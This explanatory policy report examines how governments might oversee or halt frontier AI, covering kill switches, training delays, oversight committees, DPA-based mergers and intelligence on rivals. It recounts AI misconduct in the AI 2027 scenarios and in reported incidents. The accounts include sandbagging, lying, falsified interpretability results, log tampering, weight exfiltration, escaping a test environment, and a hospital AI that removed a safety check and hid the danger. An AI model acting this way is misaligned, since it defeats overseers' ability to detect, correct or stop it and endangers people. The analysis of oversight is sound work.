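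Automation would make such an order even less effective. In *AI 2027*, removing every human researcher from OpenBrain would slow its research by only half by June 2027, so removing only the foreign researchers would presumably slow it less.

In July, a pre-release OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model and others involved were loose on the internet for four days, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). Export controls on customers would not have helped, since no customer was involved. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded to the incident with the AI Kill Switch Act, as DW reported in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Congress had not passed it by early December.

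### The emergency switch in *AI 2027*

In August 2027 of the scenario, the White House asks a small group of officials to plan for an AI that goes rogue. They consider this unlikely and worry mainly that the AI might escape and seek protection from a foreign adversary. The officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for any data centre that shows suspicious activity.

Unlike the Fable 5 letter, such a system would stop internal use and training together, whatever the nationality of the people involved, because it would cut off the data centre. To rely on it, the government would need to know every site where the model was running, have someone at each site who would obey the order, and be able to confirm that no copy had survived elsewhere. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September, though a few large data centres are easier to watch than that many separate copies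 would be.

The plan's weak point is deciding when to shut the model down. A model that copies its weights to an unknown server might set off an alarm, but Agent-4 causes trouble while it stays where its developers put it, doing research that they want and cannot fully check. Agent-3, the older model that helps oversee it, increasingly struggles to follow its work. When evidence reaches the people in charge, they still have to judge whether it is suspicious enough to justify using the switch.

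Governments may also order a shutdown too late for it to work. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down successfully. The AI Futures Project later wrote another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, partly because it thought such a model could plausibly resist. An emergency switch is most dependable for models like today's, so governments have a reason to install and test one well before they think they need it.

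### Anthropic's training delay

The clearest case of a company delaying a frontier training run was voluntary. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving models' capabilities to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

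Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Delaying one large training run by six weeks probably postpones dangerous capabilities by less than that, because much of the research that leads to stronger models can continue in the meantime. The delay also does not bind Anthropic's competitors.

The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time well. Better protection for the weights would make theft harder even if superintelligence arrived no later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the step but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes companies can build AI safely at a slower pace.

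He has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research, and has committed Anthropic to a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these waits in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In it, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay exceeds the wait, presumably because the wait recurs with each new AI model and each postponement slows work on the next. The delay is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

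Even the 60-day wait is much shorter than the extra year or two that, as Gould and Bostock note, Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. To enforce such waits, a government would also have to monitor internal use, where American officials have little legal power and the least independent information.

Outsiders also have to take the company's word that it is following a voluntary restriction. After Anthropic made some earlier, temporary changes of pace, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. To check a 14-day wait, an inspector would have to know when training ended and see records of every internal use of the model afterwards, and no federal law gives an inspector the right to either.

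## How officials and company leaders decide when evidence of danger is inconclusive

In *AI 2027*, American officials join the leading lab's executives on a committee in October 2027, after a leak about a dangerous model called Agent-4. The committee gives the officials a say in whether the lab may keep using the model for its own research. Nobody on the committee can prove that the model is misaligned, and a Chinese company is two months behind.

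### A committee created by contract

In *AI 2027*, the White House is already nervous when the memo leaks, because the speed of AI progress has repeatedly surprised it over the past year. Officials worry that the AI is misaligned, that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, and that people will lose their jobs. OpenBrain has worked for the government since 2026 under an "other transaction" agreement, a federal contract exempt from most procurement rules. The two sides amend this contract to create the Oversight Committee, a joint management body of company leaders and several government employees.

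A contract amendment is quick because it needs neither Congress nor a court, but the company normally has to agree to it, which may be why OpenBrain's leaders keep so much power. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts but backs off when employees protest. It then tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

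### The evidence about Agent-4

OpenBrain's worried researchers bring the committee several odd results. When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. Noise usually makes a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been trying to do those tasks badly. Probes of the model's internal activity suggest that copies are thinking about deception and AI takeover when their work gives them no reason to. The researchers have also deliberately made models misaligned and found that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove the misalignment.

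They want the company to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against it.

Other researchers and executives reply that probes often give false alarms. They argue that the deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain could miss misalignment, but not that Agent-4 is misaligned. They doubt that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do much harm in a secure data centre while the older Agent-3 monitors it. They add that a slowdown would give up America's lead over the Chinese company DeepCent, unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring, with research continuing at almost full speed.

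Sensible people could disagree about these results. Suppose a committee member starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, and that each of three warning signs is twice as likely to appear if it is misaligned as if it is not. The member should raise the estimate to 67% if the signs are independent, but only to 33% if all three come from the same quirk in the tools and so count as one sign.

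Whether either estimate justifies slowing down depends on how bad it would be to lose the lead. Suppose that slowing down certainly loses the lead, and that continuing leads to AI takeover if Agent-4 is misaligned. Slowing down is better when the probability of misalignment is greater than the harm of losing the lead divided by the harm of takeover. A member who thinks takeover is ten times as bad should vote to slow down if that probability is above 10%, as it is in both estimates. For a member who thinks takeover is twice as bad, the threshold is 50%, and the vote depends on whether the warning signs are independent. A member who thinks Chinese dominance would be just as bad as takeover would never vote to slow down.

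Because DeepCent is only two months behind, losing the lead seems both likely and close. But the argument for racing also assumes that the Chinese could control the AI that won them the race. In the race ending, DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, and it makes a deal with OpenBrain's AI at the expense of humans in both countries. A member who took that possibility seriously would have less reason to fear coming second.

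### Two votes of six to four

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, because of public pressure and its own fears of misalignment. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Two members switching sides would be enough to change either result to the other.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain's leaders are too quick to believe they have dealt with the risk. The company edits the model's written principles and retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment.

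After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running while it investigates. It first locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies had been communicating, so they have to write to each other in English, and weaker models can read every message. The copies now have to invent new lies to support their old ones, and the alignment team uses the new lies to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its expertise. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, ask each the same questions about its research, and get contradictory answers. The team concludes that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries about how AI models work internally so that it could align the next model to itself, and OpenBrain then shuts it down.

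Locking the memory was much less disruptive than a shutdown, and it produced the evidence that justified one. A committee that required proof before taking any action would probably never have obtained that evidence. The chief executive's proposed compromise was also meant to improve monitoring, but it left Agent-4 working at almost full speed and with most of its freedom to coordinate.

The two endings of *AI 2027* have the same officials, contract, evidence and foreign rival until the vote. The government's capacity is therefore the same in the ending where everyone dies and the one where humans stay in control, which counts against reading the scenario as a story about a state simply too weak to intervene. *AI 2027* does not present the endings as equally plausible, though. The race ending was written first because it seemed most likely, and the other was written afterward as the most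 likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point.

The government's capacity changes after the vote. The outside researchers presumably existed in September, and OpenBrain could have cleared them earlier, but it clears them only once the committee wants an answer.

The members who opposed slowing down turn out to be right that it would erode OpenBrain's lead. Agent-4 could speed up research 70-fold, while Safer-1, the more transparent model that replaces it, manages barely 20-fold. DeepCent catches up by December, whereas in the race ending it falls three months behind. America stays competitive after slowing down largely because the president forces other American labs to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, giving OpenBrain five times as much as DeepCent. Without that second intervention, the vote to slow down might have looked like a mistake by the end of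 the year.

### What the committee cannot check

The committee learns about Agent-4 from OpenBrain's staff and tools. The executives are judging their own product, and the officials belong to an administration that has just told the public it has the company under control, so both groups have reasons to welcome reassuring evidence. A separate team of government testers would at least have given them a second opinion. A rule agreed months earlier about how much evidence was enough would have been harder to relax once the lead over China was at stake.

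In the slowdown ending, the committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Some members fantasize about using the AI they oversee to take over the world. The committee therefore requires its full membership to approve changes to the AI's principles and lets every member read the others' conversations with it. These rules protect the members from one another but give Congress and the courts no way to check the committee.

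Dependence on the company becomes far more dangerous in the race ending, because OpenBrain comes to depend on its AI. By November, Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 designed, can predict what evidence would make the committee stop, and ensures that none appears. It builds a tool for reading a model's thoughts that gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. People who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists. The committee still has the formal power to stop the project but no longer has an independent way to learn that the AI is dangerous.

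### A government that runs its own tests

In the AI Futures Project's later scenario about competing AIs, the government has better evidence. Steven Veld, a fellow in the MATS research training programme, wrote it with help from the project's team. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, alignment is slightly easier, and the government reacts somewhat more competently.

In this scenario, the US government gets better at overseeing AI only after people die. In the first half of 2027, a hospital network asks an AI to update its drug-dispensing software. The AI removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. Its logs show that it had identified the danger and did not tell the engineers. Congress then approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI, and requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy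 the weights of their frontier models for testing. This requirement is in place before anyone outside OpenBrain hears of Agent-4.

When the memo leaks, the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's model, to test each other. The companies hand over both models' memories and logs, and the department runs isolated copies, which carry out hundreds of tests in a week. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its logs and points out everything suspicious Elara-3 has done. The department combines its judgement with that of CAISI and other experts. The White House decides that it cannot allow a model that is "more likely than not to be misaligned" to keep running, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy.

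A threshold of 50% fits someone who thinks takeover is about twice as bad as losing the lead, so this White House is not reckless about China. It also gives up less by stopping because the country can continue with Elara-3, while the committee in the original story has no comparable American model to turn to. Having several leading labs intensifies the race but also makes it easier to give up any one model.

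The better decision comes too late, because Agent-4 expected trouble and had already helped Chinese hackers steal its weights. Copies later spread to computers around the world. Humans survive, but two misaligned AIs end up with three quarters of the universe beyond Earth. In this scenario the government can test a model and order a shutdown, but it cannot tell that the model has already escaped.

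Competence explains only part of the difference between the scenarios. Veld is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, which is partly why Elara-3 turns out to be trustworthy. Kokotajlo says the upheaval and the treaty that ends it feel a bit too fast and optimistic to him, but that such things happen "quite often" in the project's exercises.

### What players do in exercises

In the roughly 25 tabletop exercises that informed *AI 2027*, and in similar exercises, a facilitator tells the players how the world responds to their decisions. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a first-hand account of a later exercise, in which a member of the *AI 2027* team guided the players and AI advanced as quickly as it does in that scenario.

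Intelligence Rising is an older game about the AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. The research organization RAND runs a third series, in which participants play the president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four sessions about a rogue AI.

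| Series | Players | Design |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | People playing presidents, chief executives and AIs | AI advances at roughly the pace of *AI 2027* |
| Intelligence Rising | Usually four teams, representing governments and AI companies | A board game lasting four to five hours |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | 50 people in four groups, including 17 current or former US officials | Two hours and two rounds, ending in advice to the president |

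The details of Intelligence Rising's format come from Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

No team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deploying a system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators almost always offered that choice. Few games produced an agreement to slow down, and players often broke the agreements they made. Players in Kokotajlo's games often wait for a shock before they intervene, but he also recalls dramatic treaties, so they do sometimes slow down.

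RAND's participants were more ready to act. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants thought an attack by China would be an act of war and call for an assertive response. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. They could not do all this at once, so they looked for steps that would be useful no matter who was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

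Doubt about what would happen next made these participants favour more aggressive action, even when it would be disruptive. In the race ending, the committee instead takes the lack of proof as a reason to continue. The 26 deaths most likely explain the difference, since Agent-4 has not visibly hurt anyone when the committee votes. Agent-4 is also the main reason that OpenBrain is ahead.

Smith and colleagues do not count how many participants wanted to slow AI development, take over a company or race ahead, so their results cannot confirm or contradict those of the 43 games. They also settle the hardest question for the players by telling them in the second round that autonomous AIs carried out the attack.

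Another RAND exercise comes closer to the committee's dilemma. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China announces a $200 billion project to build, within a year, artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people at intellectual work). An American company says it has already succeeded and asks Washington for help. Rich Girven, who works on the series, writes that one theme across six sessions was the need for credible technical verification. Experienced policymakers noticed they could not judge the company's claim for themselves. The Oversight Committee has much the same problem with OpenBrain's assurances.

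### How far a game can count as evidence

None of the 43 Intelligence Rising games had a safety delay. If the games were a random sample of possible AI races, this would suggest that fewer than about 7% of such races would have one, but the sample is far from random. The games share a design and a small group of facilitators, so a rule that rewards speed too generously would affect all of them, and playing another hundred would not correct it.

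The AI Futures exercises also risk circular reasoning. The early games shaped *AI 2027*, and later games adopt its pace of progress. When an AI in one of these games outwits its overseers within months, that mostly reflects what the designers already believed. The players' choices are better evidence than the AI's abilities, since the designers do not make those choices, but players still base them on what the facilitator says. If Narayanan and Kapoor designed the game, automated research would soon hit bottlenecks, a two-month delay would do little harm, and the same players might well vote to wait.

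It is hard to tell which way the players' attitudes bias the results. People who choose to play a game about AI catastrophe are probably more worried about it than the average cabinet secretary, which should make them more cautious. But they may also take more risks, because their choices have no real consequences and careful delay is dull to play. The senior officials in RAND's exercises are a better guide to how such people reason, though only 17 of the 50 participants had worked in government and 11 of those were in the same session. Girven says RAND's series, which had reached 52 sessions across nine scenarios, aims for preparedness, not prediction. The exercises suit that aim well, because a group that keeps asking for information or powers it lacks has found a real gap, whether or not the scenario is likely.

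Real decisions have already differed from those in the games. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from general sale, which is close to something no Intelligence Rising team would do. Officials forced Fable 5 offline on disputed evidence, so governments do not always wait when they are in doubt. But those officials gave up little, because the decision left most of Anthropic's research alone and was easy to reverse. No real government has yet faced the Oversight Committee's choice of whether to give up the model that does most of its country's leading AI research while a rival is two months behind.

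## Nationalizing labs or merging them under government control

In *AI 2027*, government officials join OpenBrain's Oversight Committee and gain a say in running the company. This is soft nationalization, in which the government controls a lab through contracts, orders or shared management without owning it. Full nationalization would make the lab state property. The US government did neither in 2026, but it threatened to compel one lab to serve the military on the military's terms, and it asked Congress for $46 billion to build AI computing facilities.

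### From contract terms to ownership

| Arrangement | What the government gains | Company's consent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security conditions in a contract | Better protection against theft, but little say over research | Needed | OpenBrain's contract in February 2027 |
| Shared management | Votes on which models the lab may use | Needed, at least formally | OpenBrain's Oversight Committee |
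| Compelled contract | Work for the government ahead of other customers | Not needed | Threat against Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Forced merger of computing power | One large project in place of several | Not needed | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* |
| Minority shareholding | A share of the profits, and perhaps some votes | Usually needed | 10% of the chipmaker Intel, 2025 |
| Full ownership | Power to appoint managers and direct research | Not needed if Congress legislates and pays compensation | No frontier lab so far |

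Owning part of a company may give the government less control than a contract does. The US government's Intel shares came without a board seat, whereas in the AI 2027 scenario, officials on the Oversight Committee can vote to stop OpenBrain's main research model.

### The memo and the merger in *AI 2027*

Someone in the fictional administration first suggests nationalizing OpenBrain in February 2027, after the company demonstrates Agent-2. Other cabinet officials think it is too early. A staffer drafts a memo giving the president options from business as usual to full nationalization. The president's advisers from the technology industry warn that nationalizing would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for adding security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. China steals Agent-2 before the requirements can make a difference.

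Full nationalization that month would probably not have prevented the theft either, since a change of owner would not have removed the spies already inside the company. It might have helped later by giving officials information about Agent-4 that did not depend on OpenBrain's executives.

The president goes much further in the slowdown ending. He uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and make them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, so the five companies must have given up about one and a half times as much as OpenBrain originally had. The scenario gives little detail about their response, though they would have had a strong reason to sue.

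### How the DPA could redirect computing power

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. The government often uses it simply to spend money. The Defense Department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests about $30 billion for DPA purchases, including loans and purchase commitments for suppliers of missile parts, chemicals, microelectronics and critical minerals.

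The act also contains powers of compulsion, and a president could use them to concentrate computing power in a few steps:

1. The president determines that an AI project is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, which the act defines broadly.
2. A federal agency places a priority order with a company that runs data centres. The company generally has to accept the order and fill it before those of its other customers.
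3. If priority orders do not free enough capacity, the president allocates it, for example by telling each data-centre owner what share of its chips to reserve for the project.
4. The other labs make do with the remaining chips. They can still employ researchers and sell their existing models, but may be unable to train a new frontier model.

The government or its contractor pays for the computing power, and the act protects a supplier from liability to customers whose orders it has to delay. Anyone who wilfully disobeys can face a fine or up to a year in prison.

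The larger the share of chips reserved, the more this slows a rival. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and plans to use 80,000 for a three-month training run. An order reserving 60% of its chips would leave 40,000, and the same run would take about six months. Reserving 95% would stretch it to four years, which amounts to a ban.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that such orders could produce much the same result as nationalization without the government taking over any company. She thinks the act, read literally, appears to allow this, but that the feasibility of this approach is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

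A challenge could rest on several grounds. The president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Advanced chips might pass that test. It would be harder to show that Congress meant a law about military supplies to let a president close five companies' research projects for the benefit of a sixth. The Supreme Court has often required clear authorization from Congress for measures of great economic importance.

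The act also no longer includes a power to seize property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. An order to rent out computing time would therefore be easier to defend than one to hand over the data centres.

President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike from interrupting wartime production. He relied on his general constitutional powers instead of the DPA, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, which was very quick for a court. At Safer-1's 20-fold pace in the slowdown ending, eight weeks of work would equal roughly three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A president who lost the case might by then have got most of what he wanted from the merger.

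### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought the labs would join more or less voluntarily, without the government having to buy them. They would come to deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, and their core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and that private executives should not command it.

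In November of that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project. By December 2026 no such project existed, though Aschenbrenner's dates had not yet passed.

The defence-contractor comparison has held up less well. Lockheed gets most of its revenue from the US government and could hardly refuse its main customer, but a lab that can raise far more from investors than it earns from the Pentagon can afford to turn the Pentagon down. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to eWeek, Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors the following May, more than 300 times the maximum value of its contract.

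### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had passed 18 months of vetting to work on top-secret projects. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed.

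Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and it argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping that use.

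Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026 and gave them three days to accept. If they refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

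Anthropic could also have contested an order under the DPA. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can normally reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's usual terms of sale, or if the order is for a service the supplier does not perform. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were part of its usual terms and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model and that a private company's policy cannot override national defence. No court has settled the question, because Hegseth chose the label over the DPA.

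Chief executive Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off Claude within days.

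The government still wanted Anthropic's models. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the label, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei a new draft contract, saying they were "very close". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, which the NSA had reportedly begun to use.

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the ban in March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government had set out its entire rationale in a four-page memorandum. By the time of the August ruling, its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot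 inspect.

The appeals court in Washington, which was considering the other statute, took the opposite view on 25 September, when two of its three judges upheld the label. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

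On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

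The dispute is good evidence that the administration will coerce a leading lab, but weaker evidence that it wants to run one. Hegseth wanted to remove limits on how the military used a finished model, and he asked for no say over Anthropic's research. When he failed, he pushed the company out of government work, although an administration planning a national project would have needed its researchers. A more determined attempt at control would have carried out the threat to invoke the Defense Production Act.

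The litigation also suggests how courts might handle a forced merger. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Closing five companies' projects would do far more damage, so a court might be quicker to intervene. But if the president cited an emergency, judges could well let the order stand until they had heard full arguments, by which time the computing power would have moved.

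### Government computers and public shares

A government could also build its own facilities and leave the labs alone. The Pentagon's budget overview requests $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", which Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes as a multi-year investment in a "sovereign AI arsenal". The money would replace scattered clusters of chips with a shared system that includes government-owned computing centres, a "strategic training core" and portable computers for troops in the field. Some of the money would pay for facilities that contractors own and operate.

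DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres and their chips. This may be part of the $46 billion, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

The facilities could train models, but the request is a poor match for the project Aschenbrenner had in mind. The request emphasizes military computing and does not propose bringing the labs' researchers together. The sum is also modest by the industry's standards. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain alone has spent $100 billion on data centres by late 2025.

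Congress may not provide the money anyway. The $46 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported doubts among Senate appropriators as early as June. In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate's spending bill included nearly $69 billion of the package but gave priority to missile defence, drones and munitions.

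Proposals for public ownership have mostly been about sharing the profits. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take 50% of leading AI companies through a wealth fund. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders he supported the general idea but not such a large share. Trump was also interested and spoke of "a partnership with the American public". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a *Financial Times* report that by July Altman was suggesting that each leading company give US sovereign funds 5% of its equity.

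A 50% holding with voting rights could give the government real control over research, but a 5% holding would give it very little. The smaller holding could even make intervention less likely, because halting a model would reduce the value of the public's shares. Some senators are wary of government shareholding more generally. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reported that a Senate defence panel wanted an oversight board for the Pentagon's investments.

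By the autumn the administration was moving away from government control. When it announced its accord with six AI companies in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the industry over regulating it, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

### Whether one project would be safer

Security is the most practical argument for central control. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect model weights from a determined foreign state without government help. But the government can provide guards, secure buildings and intelligence without merging the labs. A merger would leave fewer sites to defend but make a successful theft much more damaging, since a spy in the one remaining project could take everything.

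A merger would also end the race between American labs. Anthropic's six-week training delay gives its competitors time to gain on it, while a single national project would have only foreign competitors. But the Chinese government could see an American Manhattan Project as a bid for dominance and speed up its own work, which would replace the commercial race with a military one.

The most serious objection, which Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor would share, is that whoever ran the project would hold enormous power. Aschenbrenner would answer that private control is worse, because elected governments face constitutional checks that chief executives do not.

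Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AI, but describes how it could build some of those checks into a project. Congress would create a board of technical experts that would have to approve each new model before the project trained it. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. She also wants the project's leaders to remain free to give up on building AGI quickly if they find they cannot do it safely. OpenBrain's committee has no such independent check.

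Her proposals would also get warnings to top officials faster. Teams would report on a fixed schedule, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

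Such safeguards work only if the executive respects them. Congress had required written findings and consultation before a defence secretary could use the supply-chain label, but Lin found that Hegseth announced it first and produced the justification afterwards. A president in a hurry could treat an expert board the same way. The board would need some power of its own, such as control over access to the chips, to enforce a refusal.

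Losing talent is a more immediate risk. Researchers can resign, and many could not get security clearances because they are foreign citizens. In the scenario, AI does more of the research over time, so losing researchers in a 2027 takeover would slow the work less than losing them in 2025. But OpenBrain still needs people for alignment, including the outside researchers who help expose Agent-4.

A single project could also fail all at once, without the fallback of another lab's model that exists in Veld's scenario. Having several teams within the project try different approaches would help, if they did not all build on the same model.

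The timing of the merger may matter more than its legal form. In the slowdown ending, the president concentrates computing power after the committee has turned against Agent-4, so the extra chips give a more trustworthy model time to catch up. Doing so a few months earlier would have given Agent-4 two and a half times as much computing power.

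## What intelligence agencies know about rival nations' AI progress

The Oversight Committee's vote in *AI 2027* depends almost as much on how far China lags as on the evidence about Agent-4. Officials may race when they have time to slow down if American agencies overestimate China's progress, while an underestimate means that a slowdown will set the United States back more than officials expect.

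### What shows from outside

A large AI project is hard to hide physically. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and the buildings that hold them need cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph. Labs also advertise for staff, buy from suppliers who keep records, and publish some of their work.

| Sign | What an agency can infer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
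| Data centres in satellite images | Their size, location and building schedule | What the chips inside are doing |
| Power supply and waste heat | An upper limit on the computing power in use | How efficiently the lab uses it |
| Chip sales and customs records | Roughly how many chips a country has | Smuggled chips, and chips a lab rents abroad |
| Published models and papers | What the lab could do some months ago, and often how | Anything the lab keeps back |
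| Job adverts and staff moves | New priorities | Whether the work succeeds |

Chinese labs publish a good deal about their methods. Kyle Chan, an analyst who testified to the House select committee on China in April 2026, described how DeepSeek had reduced the computing power its models need and how a competitor, Z.ai, then adopted the technique. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had found a more efficient way to process very long documents. Chan could cite the labs' own papers for much of this.

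None of these signs shows how far a lab has automated its research. Chips use about the same amount of power whether the AI models running on them are doing research or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, an agency would need a spy, a defector or intercepted messages.

### Why algorithms are harder to watch

Satellites and trade records can track a rival's computing power reasonably well, but not its algorithms. *AI 2027* assumes that the two contribute equally to AI progress before any research speedup. A research progress multiplier of *m* then raises algorithms' share to *m*/(*m* + 1), which is 91% at a multiplier of 10 and 98% at 50. An agency that measured only computing power, even perfectly, would therefore miss a larger share of the rival's progress as the rival's research sped up.

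A Chinese lab with a third of an American lab's computing power could make up the difference with algorithms three times as efficient. If human researchers can triple efficiency in a year, the lab would need a year to reach the American lab's present level. If AI made that research ten times faster, the lab would need about five weeks, and satellite images of its data centres would show no change during that time.

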